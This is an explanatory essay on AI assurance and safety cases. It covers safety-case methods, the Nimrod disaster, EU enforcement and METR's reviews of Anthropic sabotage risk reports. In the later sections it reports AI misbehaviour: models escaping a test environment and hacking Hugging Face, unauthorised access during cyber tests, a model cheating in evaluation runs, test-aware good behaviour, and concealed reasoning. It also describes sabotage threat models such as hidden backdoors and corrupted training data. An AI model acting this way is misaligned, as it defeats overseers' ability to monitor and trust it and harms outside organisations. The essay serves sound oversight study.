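# Building AI assurance capacity without mandatory safety cases

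## What AI assurance is and which skills it needs

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that justifies confidence that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from accountancy, where auditors examine a company's books so that people outside the company can rely on them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating what the measurements mean for risk, and communicating the result to the people who need it. Advertising can also produce confidence, and people outside a company often find it hard to tell whether their confidence is justified.

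A safety case, one of the documents that assurance can produce, argues step by step from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that critics objected to this approach after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because a company could follow the rules without examining the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, the system is instead presumed unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

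Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some people want the law to require safety cases from these companies, even while the cases are still weak, because developers would learn by producing the cases and reviewers would learn by judging them. Whether they could learn the same things without a legal duty depends on what there is to learn.

### A safety case in miniature

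Suppose a company wants to release a chat model. In its safety case, it claims that the model gives no serious help to an untrained person who wants to break into the control system of a water plant. Its only evidence is a test in which forty volunteers with no hacking experience each get eight hours to break into a simulated plant. Twenty may use the model and a search engine, and the other twenty only the search engine. Nobody in either group gets in. The test still leaves doubt about the claim, because a real attacker could work with the model for two months rather than eight hours.

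Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case, and this small example contains all of them. The objective defines what "safe enough" means, so the company has to decide how to measure "serious help". The evidence is the test result. The scope is this model, behind this chat service, with its present filters. If the company later lets people download the model and modify it, the case no longer applies. The argument connects the evidence to the objective by claiming that if untrained people do no better with the model than without it in a realistic simulation, the model gives them no serious help. A test report alone leaves out this argument, and the doubt about time is a doubt about whether the argument holds.

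The example is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that such arguments would fail as models improved. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards contain a dangerous ability, or that the model can be trusted not to use it, and they had no well-established methods for either argument at the time. A team that has practised only inability arguments may therefore have learnt a skill that will not stay useful for long.

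People can practise the harder arguments before they need them by writing safety case sketches, which are partial or hypothetical cases published to show what a full case would need. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, took up this work in 2024, when nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Its researchers preferred detailed sketches, even if some details were guesses, because readers can find flaws in them more easily than in high-level arguments.

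### The developer's tasks

Finding hazards comes first. Before anyone could design the test, someone at the company had to think of water plants, and then ask whether the untrained outsider was the right person to worry about. A plant technician who has a grudge and knows a little programming might gain far more from the model.

Designing the test takes a different kind of skill. The company was right to include a group without the model, because otherwise it could not have separated the model's help from the search engine's. But twenty people per group is a small sample. If the true success rate with the model were 14 per cent, all twenty volunteers would still fail about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). So, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result does not rule out that about 140 of every thousand such people would get in within a day.

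The developer must also state its assumptions. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for further training up to a set amount. Beyond those margins, the developer has to write a new case. Such conditions matter for AI because companies change their systems constantly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

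Another task is admitting gaps. Safety engineers call a reason why an argument might fail a "defeater", and the eight-hour limit is one. An honest developer writes it into the case, estimates how much it could matter, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable or what more it will do to reduce that risk. This is probably the hardest of the four tasks to do well, because the company that writes the case also profits from the release.

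All of this work can begin before the model is finished. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for mostly treating the safety case as an argument made at release, whereas safety engineers build it from the start of development until the system goes out of use. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with testing as only one step. Similarly, the company in the example might have kept certain hacking material out of the training data. The criticism applies less to some of the literature (Buhl and colleagues also tell developers to begin the case during development), but it does mean that developers need a wider range of skills.

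### The reviewer's tasks

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of the job of reviewing a safety case. Six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing one published case, or four person-months in all.

A reviewer has to find hazards the developer missed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do their own analysis of how the system could cause harm and compare it with the developer's. A reviewer who has already read the developer's list tends to think of similar hazards. In the water-plant case, a separate analysis might identify an attacker who already has a stolen password and needs help only with the last step.

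Next comes the question of whether the evidence bears on the claim. Barrett and colleagues take their method from confirmation theory, which asks whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. Write C for the claim that the model gives no serious help and E for the result that nobody got in. The strength of the evidence is then the ratio

P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false).

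Suppose a reviewer puts the top figure at 0.95. If C is false, but the model's help makes a difference only over several weeks, the volunteers might still have a 0.80 probability of failing in a day. The ratio is then about 1.2. Even if the company ran the test faultlessly, a reviewer who gave C a 50 per cent chance before the test would give it only 54 per cent afterwards.

The figures in the example are made up, and real ones are hard to defend. Barrett and colleagues kept numbers out of their main text because the probabilities were so subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They instead described the evidence as moderate support for claims about the tasks the developer had tested and weak support for the broader claims about the model in use.

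Reviewers must also know when to ask for more, which here might mean a definition of "serious help", the volunteers' chat logs, or a longer trial. Barrett and colleagues found no definition of "severe harm" in the case they reviewed and had to adopt their own, starting at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They had little contact with the company, and write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and requested the missing material before going on.

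Finally, the reviewer has to decide whether the case holds and defend that decision. The reviewer might accept the water-plant case for a release in which the company watches for users who spend weeks on industrial control systems, or reject it until someone runs a longer test. Someone will object to either decision, and the reviewer may have to justify it to the company's engineers, to its board or in court. An outside team with no power over a release can form and publish a judgement, but it gets little practice at making and defending release decisions.

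According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most reviewers know the system less well than its developers do, and manual review is slow and takes considerable expertise. Buhl and colleagues write that a good review body needs access to the model and powers to gather information, and that a regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract the right people.

### From skills to capacity

Assurance capacity means the people, methods, tools and institutions needed to do assurance well, so counting firms does not measure it. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government reported that the British AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 employees. It also reported that the quality of their services was unclear, that firms struggled to hire people with the full range of skills, and that clients often withheld the information assurance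 requires.

It also matters which part of the work people have practised. Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. Rerunning the water-plant test would be evaluation, while confirming that the volunteers had no hacking experience would be verification. A laboratory could excel at evaluation without ever having judged a whole safety case. Its skill is transferable if it still works with another developer, model or legal setting, and a country would want transferable skills in place before it needed them.

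### Five routes without a mandate

Here, a mandate means a legal duty to produce a safety case and submit it to an authority that can act on it. There are five main alternatives.

- With voluntary published safety cases, a developer chooses to write a case and publishes it for outsiders to criticise.
- Under a government testing agreement, a developer lets a public body test its models, often before release, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do in the arrangements that the US standards agency NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).
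- A transparency-report law makes developers publish safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks, along with reports on their models, but requires no approval before release.
- Funded evaluation research pays people to invent better tests and learn to use them, which is one purpose of the £11 million innovation fund in the UK government's roadmap.
- Structured access gives selected outsiders controlled use of models or internal information that the public does not get.

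The transparency-report law differs from the others on this list because it is itself a legal duty. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law mandates documents but not a safety case, because a developer can summarise what it measured without arguing that the model is safe enough.

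All five routes carry the risk that nobody learns much, along with two other dangers. One is legitimation, which happens when a test or document makes a company or product look acceptable, whether or not it is. For example, a hospital manager might read that a government institute "tested" a model and buy it for the wards, when the institute looked only at cyberattacks and approved nothing. Even if the test was excellent, the manager would be wrong to treat it as approval for hospital use.

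Safety cases can have the same problem, and mandating them would not remove it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a conclusion, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge long-standing criticism that safety cases give false assurance. They also report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

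The other danger is lock-in, where an early, weak practice becomes a standard that is difficult to raise. Suppose the eight-hour test catches on because it is cheap. Rival companies copy it, buyers ask for it by name, and a legislature eventually writes it into law. If a researcher then shows that spending two months with the model changes the result, they will have to persuade the companies, buyers and legislature to replace the test.

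Voluntary practice sometimes becomes law, and not always for the worse. California's SB 53 requires major developers to publish safety frameworks. In the law's opening findings, the state noted that these developers had already made this an industry best practice, but that reporting was still too inconsistent to leave voluntary. Brundage and colleagues expect early norms about access and disclosure to act as "soft law" that shapes what later oversight can realistically demand, which could help or hurt depending on how good those norms are.

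Six questions help to compare the routes:

- Who learns? A government test trains the government's testers, and possibly nobody at the company.
- Which tasks do they practise? Someone can design tests for years without once deciding whether a whole case holds.
- What feedback shows them their mistakes? A reviewer who wrongly passes the water-plant case may never see an attack, so the correction has to come from somewhere else, such as a second reviewer or a longer trial.
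- What can others read afterwards? A confidential review may teach the people in the room a great deal and everyone else nothing.
- What happens if a developer withdraws? Some skills and methods survive the loss of access, while others depend on seeing the next model.
- How easily do people mistake the result for approval? The single word "tested" invites that mistake far more than a published list of a reviewer's objections.

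## The case for requiring safety cases before they are good

A supporter of an early mandate can admit that the first safety cases for frontier AI will be poor. The reason to require them anyway is that developers and regulators would learn from the work, and would be better at it by the time a mistake could kill many people. The argument needs three premises:

1. People learn to write and judge safety cases mainly by writing and judging real ones (the practice premise).
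2. Without a legal duty, developers will not write them often enough, or candidly enough, for that learning to happen in time (the compulsion premise).
3. The harm from a weak first round is tolerable, and people can put its faults right in later rounds (the repair premise).

If all three are true, it makes little sense to wait for good methods, since nobody will develop them by waiting.

The practice premise is plausible because much of the skill lies in the argument. In the water-plant example, only a team that writes the case has to defend the eight-hour limit. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform, took a similar view. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a British guide for military aircraft, he saw the safety case as a way for an operator to show itself that its work was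 safe, and as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. His recommendations led to the 1992 safety case regulations for offshore installations.

The main reason to think companies won't write safety cases unless required to is that their incentives discourage it. A safety case takes up staff time just before a release, and a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can quote every gap the company admits. A company that volunteers takes on this work and risk while its competitors do not. A company that is free to choose will also tend to publish a case for the model it is surest about, so reviewers will get most of their practice on easy cases.

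The repair premise depends partly on timing. If present models can do only limited damage, a bad safety case now would do much less harm than a bad one in a few years, so it is better to make the mistakes early, provided somebody notices them.

Anyone who thinks that one of the five other routes could replace a mandate has to deny at least one of these premises.

| Route | Premise to deny | What its supporters need to show |
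|---|---|---|
| Voluntary published safety cases | Compulsion | Enough developers will publish candid cases, including for models they are unsure about |
| Government testing agreements | Practice and compulsion | Testers who have never judged a whole case could do it when the time came, and companies will keep cooperating |
| Transparency-report laws | Practice | Writing and reading risk summaries teaches most of what a full case would |
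| Funded evaluation research | Practice | People can learn enough from sketches and test problems |
| Structured access | Compulsion | Outsiders with good access can find out what a developer would not volunteer |

Supporters of transparency-report laws agree that companies need a legal duty. Their only disagreement is over whether it must be a duty to write a safety case.

### Where researchers stand

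Buhl and colleagues support much of the learning argument but stop short of its conclusion. They consider the methods immature because safety cases are new to frontier AI, many standard risk assessment techniques are hard to apply to opaque, general-purpose models, and experts disagree about how much confidence the existing tests justify. They nevertheless tell developers not to wait, because writing safety cases is probably essential to improving the methods. They count a capable review body among the main lessons from other industries, but they also expect reviewers to learn by practising. They therefore suggest provisional bodies that advise at first and later gain the power to decide.

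Developers can produce safety cases that decision-makers do not yet rely on. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to be "somewhat experimental" and warn decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust. They add that regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers clearly what they expect.

They ask developers to write safety cases for their next generation of models, share them with governments, and commit not to release later generations until a case has passed internal review. They ask governments to encourage this through voluntary commitments, set up secure ways to receive the documents, and support research such as templates and case studies. On compulsion, they only ask governments to "consider" using safety cases to check compliance with existing or future rules.

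Buhl and colleagues describe one option that comes close to a mandate. A law could require developers to submit a safety case when they deploy a frontier model, without giving the regulator power to punish them or restrict the release. Regulators would gain experience, and could take on stronger powers if evidence of serious risk appeared. Buhl and colleagues therefore accept the practice premise and, with conditions, the repair premise. But they do not argue that voluntary cooperation will fail, which a supporter of an immediate mandate most needs to show.

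Other researchers disagree about how much safety cases are worth. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of an early paper on safety cases for advanced AI, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Clymer says the exercise improved Clymer's own thinking by drawing attention to faults that are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear once a model is in use. Still, Clymer thinks publishing a case is more work than it is worth, and for the near term prefers risk reports, in which companies describe the dangers they observe without having to argue that the model is safe. Another expert, who stayed anonymous, would require safety cases, reasoning that companies want to release potentially unsafe systems and so owe everyone an argument.

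Ryan Greenblatt, who works on controlling AI systems that people cannot trust, worries that researchers writing a safety case will start looking for reasons to call the model safe. Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have only small effects on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. Buck Shlegeris, who works on the same problem, thinks AI safety researchers spend too much time on scenarios with political will for costly measures.

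These are the views of a handful of people, but they bear directly on the premises. Clymer's point about workload supports the compulsion premise, since a company that thinks publishing isn't worth the trouble will seldom publish. Greenblatt's worry counts against the practice premise, because what people learn from writing safety cases could be how to sound convincing.

### What a legal duty adds

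A requirement would most obviously add a regular flow of safety cases. Reviewers who see one from every developer at each major release can compare them, and might notice, for example, that only one company in five considered an attacker with a stolen password. They can also check last year's assumptions against what has happened since. They can do neither if only one company volunteers a case every couple of years.

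An authority can also demand evidence, such as the volunteers' chat logs in the water-plant case. Reviewers without that power, like the outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's published safety case, mostly practice judging what the company chose to show.

If a regulator can refuse a release by rejecting its safety case, the developer has a reason to look for flaws in the case first, and the reviewer has to reach a decision instead of listing reservations. But this power is harder to justify while methods are immature, because a regulator who permits a release because of a safety case is relying on that case, which Buhl and colleagues warn against. Legislators could partly address this by phasing the powers in. The authority might be able to demand evidence from the start, but refuse a release only when a model has seriously dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues already think developers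 should wait to release such models until they can make an adequate case.

Finally, a mandate gives a legislature a reason to pay for reviewers, and it need not pay for many. Suppose five developers each submit four cases a year, and each case takes the four person-months that the outsiders spent on Google DeepMind's. That is 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 person-months, or just under seven full-time reviewers. Even if harder arguments took three times as long, twenty people would be enough. Finding twenty people with the right skills will probably be harder than paying them.

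A legislature can require safety cases and neglect everything else. The British armed forces had a compulsory safety case of this kind for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

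Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, to find catastrophic hazards before they caused accidents. According to the excerpt on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case by 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority says all the organisations involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years.

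The hazard was simple. A pipe full of very hot air ran through a bay in the lower fuselage, and fuel could get into the same bay. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from a valve just in front of the bay, which could release fuel during air-to-air refuelling. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through joints and seals. Experience with the fleet had already shown that this could happen, but the safety case missed it.

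They did consider a fire in that part of the aircraft. Their reasons for not worrying about it were wrong:

- They wrote that a fire detection and suppression system protected the bay. It had neither detection nor suppression.
- They wrote that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting. Crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning.
- They relied on insulation to keep the surface of the pipe cooler. The insulation had gaps, some stretches of pipe had none, and some of what remained was in poor condition.
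- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the fleet's operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight.

A mechanic could probably have corrected most of this in an afternoon. But the engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The mistake about fire suppression may have done extra damage because, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, someone who believes an aircraft can put out a fire has less reason to think hard about how one might start.

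Independent scrutiny should have caught at least the visible gaps in the Nimrod safety case. The contractor's reports left 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a conference of nuclear engineers that the people responsible signed the case off anyway, during a PowerPoint session. He said military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security.

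This counts against the repair premise. The first round was weak, as a supporter of early mandates would expect, but the people who could have improved it did not know that it was weak. A public inquiry exposed the faults only after 14 people had died. Haddon-Cave notes that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. Railway operators had relied on consultants to write their safety cases, which were meant mainly to satisfy the regulations. Auditors had followed the paperwork and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Cullen's inquiry began to report in 2001, the year before the military made safety cases compulsory, but the military still made the same mistakes.

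The Nimrod also raises a difficulty for the premise that writing safety cases gives people practice. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft got none, because others wrote its safety case. An AI company could just as easily hire consultants to write its safety case and leave its engineers out. It is much harder for a law to make the right people think about a safety case than to make a company submit one.

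### What supporters reply

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the duty. In the same speech he called safety cases invaluable if used properly. He had recommended that the ministry make them shorter, write them in-house, and give front-line operators and mechanics a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would focus on managing risk rather than assume safety. Greenblatt has much the same worry about AI researchers, which the new name would at least partly address.

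The government acted on most of this, though the repairs came only after the disaster. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. That body, the Military Aviation Authority, still requires safety cases and gives the people who write them a detailed warning about the Nimrod. The nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors an appendix on the same shortcomings.

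Supporters can also say that the Nimrod had no separate authority able to refuse a bad safety case, which is an essential part of a mandate as defined here. The ministry that flew the aircraft had helped write its safety case. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work both Haddon-Cave and the Military Aviation Authority use, argued that safety cases need skilled critics as well as skilled authors, and that organisations too often lack the critics.

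This seems right, but it weakens the learning argument. If a mandate works only where capable reviewers already exist, creating them cannot be the main reason for a mandate. Buhl and colleagues' provisional bodies offer a solution, because their members could practise before anybody relied on their verdicts. But such a body could also begin with voluntary submissions, so supporters of a mandate still have to show that there would be too few of these.

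Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised the use of safety cases in regulation. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that her paper gives too much space to the Nimrod disaster, and that published data, including data from the North Sea, do not support one of her statements. Wilkinson adds that the paper does not show that safety cases fail to work, and that Leveson did not set out to show it. One failure, however well documented, is weak evidence of how often safety cases fail. Estimating that would also require counting the fires that good safety cases prevented, which inquiries do not investigate.

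### The European Union's Model Reports

The European Union has the nearest legal counterpart to a safety case mandate for frontier AI, combining a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must take measures against risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The Act does not require them to write a safety case to do this.

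The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way of complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a covered model on the market. In the report, the company has to justify its judgement that the remaining risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Such a report is close to a safety case and goes well beyond the summaries that American state laws require.

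Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets its obligations under the Act. The AI Office receives the Model Reports and can assess them, and the Code asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. But a company does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

Companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, obtain access to them and order companies to correct problems, as the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their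 access to the market. The EU can therefore stop a company from selling a model, even though it has no system of advance approval.

The month before, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

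It may not have enough people to do so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for these powers had 36 staff just before they took effect. On the estimate above, reviewing twenty safety cases a year would take seven of those staff, or twenty if the cases were much harder. That would leave 16 to 29 people to test models and enforce the rest of the rules against some of the richest companies in the world.

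By early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Companies do not have to publish their Model Reports in full, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer's second report is better argued than its first.

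## The case for voluntary published safety cases with outside review

When a company publishes its safety cases, anyone can check whether its arguments improve from one case to the next. Critics can point out gaps, other developers can copy what works, and researchers with no contacts at the company can practise on real arguments instead of invented ones.

A regulator who receives a poor safety case has to either rely on it or block the release, but an outside reviewer with no legal role can explain why the argument is inadequate without having to make that choice.

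Supporters of this route reject the premise that developers will publish safety cases and accept outside review only if compelled. Their best example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Since 2025 it has published risk reports that argue, claim by claim, that its models pose little danger, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, has reviewed several of them.

### The cyber template of 2024

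In 2024, developers already tested whether their models could help hackers, and treated poor scores as a reason to release. They seldom spelled out why a poor score meant that the release was safe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the reasoning for an inability argument about cyberattacks. In simplified form it has four levels:

1. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the company releases it.
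2. Below this, the developer lists risk scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technical person with no hacking expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. For each scenario, the developer picks proxy tasks that it can safely test. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
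4. The developer runs the tests and shows that the model's scores stay below the apprentice's level.

The argument works from the bottom up. If the model is bad at the exercises, and the exercises resemble the real work, the model could not help the attacker in the scenario much. If the list of scenarios is good enough, the cyber risk is acceptable.

Setting out the argument this way makes missing evidence easier to see. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues warn that volunteers in such experiments may not have a real attacker's motives, and that the lack of reliable data makes inability arguments less credible. Testers may also be tempted to choose exercises that the model fails, since their employer wants to release it. A hostile state might train the model on a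 private collection of software flaws, which could bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed.

Goemans and colleagues' advice to test at least the easiest scenarios seems doubtful. They reason that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere, but a skilled attacker can split up a job and give the model only the parts it does well. They themselves note that someone with technical skills could build the model into an automated agent that achieves more than a person chatting with it would.

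They also treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later researchers add probabilities, which could make a big difference. Suppose the argument needs five claims: that the scenarios are complete, the exercises realistic, the pass mark right, the testing thorough and the scores correct. If a reviewer gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The model might still be safe if one claim were false, but the argument would no longer show it.

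The template is now of little use for the most capable models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A developer would struggle to argue that such models are unable to help a hacker.

AISI's researchers, some of whom had worked on the template, then worked on the arguments developers would need next. They published a sketch of a control safety case, which relies on safeguards instead of the model's inability to cause harm. AISI's Benjamin Hilton and colleagues also described open problems, including which notation a safety case should use and what its top claim should be.

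### October 2025: the pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report of this kind, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations that its own safety framework might later impose. The report assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a backdoor in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

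METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what the reviewers saw. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into successive models.

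One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

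METR's main dispute with Anthropic was about reasoning that a model never writes down. METR thought Opus 4 could have learnt to recognise a test and behave well in it without showing this in its chain of thought, which would make the alignment tests less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited. The review's objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier version to 3 significant and 9 minor in the final one, though some of the final objections were new.

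Anthropic wrote that drafting the report and working with the reviewers had led it to substantially revise its account of the threats. It said this work had also supported changes to how it trains models, intended to make their reasoning easier to monitor. This is good evidence for the voluntary route, because the company changed its training as well as its documentation without a regulator's involvement.

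### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read a draft internal review and the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They thought the redactions were reasonable but would have made part of one passage public.

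The reviewers again doubted the alignment tests, this time with evidence of their own. While measuring what the models could do, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, against five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different procedures for the two models. But Anthropic's tests had missed some of the bad behaviour METR knew about, and METR suspected there was more.

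It also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on an internal survey, and reported that 0 of 16 employees believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. At first, three had called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but they changed their answers after the company followed up.

In one exchange, Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had flaws in its method, and that the model was probably less capable than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that the report's other experiments had undetected flaws.

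METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. In one of them, it had asked the company to state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Its objections to the alignment tests and the survey remained.

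### May 2026: the survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, a broader document. METR reviewed the section on automated research, which considers whether a model could take over scientific work and speed it up dangerously. Most of the company's tests of this ability no longer told it much, because the model scored near the top, so the survey had to carry most of the argument:

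1. None of the 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software.
2. So the model is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields.
4. So the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field is very low.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds fault with every step except the conclusion.

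The survey's answer options could not support the first step, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would tick the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent. The answer is equally probable in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it does not help a reader choose between them. Even if every employee had ticked that box straight away, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

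The survey's wording may also have pushed people towards the answer the company needed. Its introduction described the survey as a main input in deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the heading over the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only the company's summaries of them.

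One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the company had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

The argument had other problems that a better survey would not have fixed. METR pointed out that AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for instance if models ran and analysed all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. METR thought the third step was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument that AI research would come before dangerous work in fields such as biology.

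METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged that the report did not adequately support it. Its agreement rested on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone.

A pre-release reviewer would not have had those months of public use to rely on. METR writes that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might have treated some of the faults as critical. The section would probably have failed as a safety case for release.

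Anthropic planned few corrections. METR expected it to disclose the missing answer and to say that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to supporting software, a word the report had left out. Correcting the survey itself would mean running a new one. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 per cent. METR published reviews of both the original report and the expected revision, and advises readers to use the review of the original, so the corrections do not hide the mistake.

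### What the writers and reviewers practised

Anthropic's staff practised most of the developer's tasks. They described hazards, stated the assumptions behind their conclusions, and defended their evidence to people who could see much of the underlying material. The May review also gave them detailed feedback on the design of one test.

A company can discover problems while preparing material for outside reviewers, before they have read it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The next month, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

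METR's staff practised judging whether evidence supports a claim and asking for more when it does not. They rated each major claim for the quality of the information, the strength of the reasoning and their own agreement. They used almost the same scheme in all three reviews, and other reviewers could now copy it. They also found a few hazards, noting in the pilot that a model could hold back safety research by steering a team towards the wrong questions, even if it carried out every experiment properly. But they mostly worked from Anthropic's list of hazards, while Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do their own analysis.

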